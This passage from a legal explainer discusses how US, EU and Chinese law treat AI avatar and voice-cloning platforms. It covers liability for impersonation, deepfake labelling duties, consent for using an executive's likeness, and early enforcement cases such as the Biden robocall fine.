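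An avatar platform can probably defend itself well under Tennessee's law by arguing that its main purpose is to make avatars of people who agree. Its consent check would be good evidence for that. A platform that relies on a ticked box could make the same argument less convincingly. Illinois creates a different risk because liability there depends on what the platform knew. If the finance chief reports a fake avatar of herself and the platform lets the customer keep using it, the platform could become liable from that point.

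Platforms face more risk over the likenesses they sell themselves. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors alleged that the voice cloning company Lovo obtained their recordings under false pretences and sold clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but allowed the claims under the state's Civil Rights Law and consumer protection law to continue. The judge didn't decide whether Lovo had done anything wrong, but the ruling shows that the Civil Rights Law, an old law about pictures in advertisements, can apply to a company that offers synthetic voices. The same reasoning could extend to stock avatars.

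US platforms may also cite section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that others provide. This defence is stronger for a website that hosts a customer's video than for a platform whose software generated the face and voice. Courts haven't settled whether section 230 covers content made by generative AI.

In the EU, a provider that fails to mark its output can be fined, but Article 50 doesn't make it liable for what an impostor says in a properly marked video. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, and member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. A company that pays a fake finance chief can't use the directive to recover the money, because it compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data.

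### Posing as a company officer

The US Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, in effect since April 1, 2024, prohibits materially and falsely posing as a business or one of its officers, whether or not the impostor uses AI. "Officer" includes executives, such as finance chiefs, as well as employees and agents, so the rule covers the frauds in which callers posed as chief executives. The agency can ask a federal court for civil penalties and for money to repay victims, but a civil penalty is hard to collect from a criminal abroad who has already converted the money into cryptocurrency.

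The FTC also proposed two extensions in February 2024. One would have covered the impersonation of individuals. The other would have covered companies that supply goods or services when they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use them for illegal impersonation. The agency asked whether the second should include AI platforms that create images, video or text.

The phrase "reason to know" would have been the important part for avatar platforms. Suppose a new customer uploads a photo of a bank's finance chief, fails face matching five times and passes on the sixth. A platform that ignored this pattern might have had reason to know something was wrong. Platforms could reasonably object that many honest people also fail repeatedly, and that a vague standard would push them to reject anyone unusual.

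The FTC held a hearing on the proposal in January 2025 but didn't adopt it that year. The agency has since moved away from this kind of liability. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that it had accused of helping users produce fake reviews. It said that the complaint hadn't met the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. The FTC therefore seems unlikely to adopt the proposal as first written.

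### One avatar, two videos

Suppose the finance chief has agreed in writing to an avatar, and her employer uses it for two videos in the autumn of 2026. One presents quarterly results to staff, and the other advertises the company's new savings product to the public in Germany, California and New York.

| Who | Internal results update | Public advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, under EU law | Marks the file | Marks the file |
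| Employer, under EU law | Shows a visible label | Shows a visible label |
| Platform, under Californian law, if it has over one million monthly users | Adds a hidden disclosure and offers a visible label | Does the same |
| Employer, under Californian law | Can decline the visible label | Can decline the visible label |
| Employer, under New York's advertising rule | No duty, because this isn't an advertisement | Probably no duty for the finance chief, but a duty for an invented presenter |
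| Finance chief's permission | The company needs a valid contract and, in Europe, a legal basis for using her data | It also needs her written consent to advertising in New York |

For the internal video, the simplest solution is a label in the corner from the first frame. The same file can then go to offices in Munich and San Francisco, even though only the Munich office needs the label. A sentence in the intranet's terms of use wouldn't be enough, because few employees read them.

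The advertisement needs more care because several companies may be involved. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that commissions an advertisement but doesn't decide whether or how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer. The finance chief's employer couldn't rely on this if it supplied her avatar and asked the agency to use it. The companies should agree in the contract who adds the label and who checks that it is still there after the agency cuts a 30-second version to six seconds.

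The EU allows a lighter disclosure for obviously creative or fictional works. An advertisement can sometimes qualify, but one in which a finance chief simply explains interest rates is informative and commercial, so it needs the ordinary label. A US company must also comply if it directs the advertisement at viewers in the EU.

Her permission for the first video may not extend to the second. She agreed to inform colleagues about results, but the advertisement uses her face to sell a product to strangers. Unless her agreement explicitly covers advertising, the company should ask her again.

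### Should the law prescribe a consent check?

None of these laws requires an avatar platform to compare faces or test for liveness. New York requires written consent to use a person's likeness in advertising, and the GDPR requires an organisation that relies on consent to be able to prove it. China's 2023 rules on synthetic media come closer by requiring services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. These services must also verify the real identity of the account holder, who may be the impostor.

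The Digital Omnibus goes further on intimate images. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that make such images of people without their consent. For systems intended to make intimate images, its recitals call for means of "reliable collection and demonstration of consent of the depicted person", but the law specifies no method. Recitals explain a law rather than adding duties to it, and no equivalent recital covers business avatars.

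There is a good case for requiring a check, because the person at risk is often not the platform's customer and so can't choose a careful supplier. Consumer Reports' test of voice cloning services showed how easily an impostor can find a careless one. A legal minimum would also stop platforms with a proper check from losing impatient customers to those with only a tickbox.

The main objection to a mandatory consent check is that criminals can use free software, which a rule for platforms wouldn't cover. The check would also make millions of ordinary users submit to face analysis to catch a few impostors. Some honest people would fail it and need another way to prove who they are. The cost would burden small platforms more than large ones.

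A law that prescribed a particular technique could also become outdated quickly, as the advice to have callers cover their faces has. Lawmakers could set a required result instead. For example, they could require platforms that make avatars of real people to have an independent laboratory test their consent process, and to publish the error rates. Platforms would also have to offer a manual check to people who refuse face analysis. This seems better than either a compulsory face scan or having no rule, as now, since Europe already has a technical specification for such tests.

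### Enforcement so far

Customers have had to disclose deepfakes under the EU's labelling rules for only four months, and the extension for older systems ended this week. National authorities can act on their own initiative, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. An employee who notices an unlabelled avatar of the finance chief could therefore start a case without having suffered any harm.

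Impersonation rules have a longer record. In the first year of its impersonation rule, the FTC brought five cases and helped take down 13 websites that posed as the agency. The early cases included student debt relief businesses that allegedly claimed false links to the US Department of Education. These were ordinary impersonation schemes that didn't depend on synthetic executives.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) imposed the best-known US penalty for a cloned voice. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and the phone company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million. Both penalties were based on caller ID rules, so regulators didn't have to show that anyone had skipped a consent check. The FCC did not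 penalize the supplier of the voice software.

The Consumer Federation of America's complaint against Speechify could test the supplier's position more directly. If regulators accept the allegation and decide that relying on a checkbox is an unfair practice under general consumer law, other suppliers would have a strong reason to improve their checks even without a new statute.
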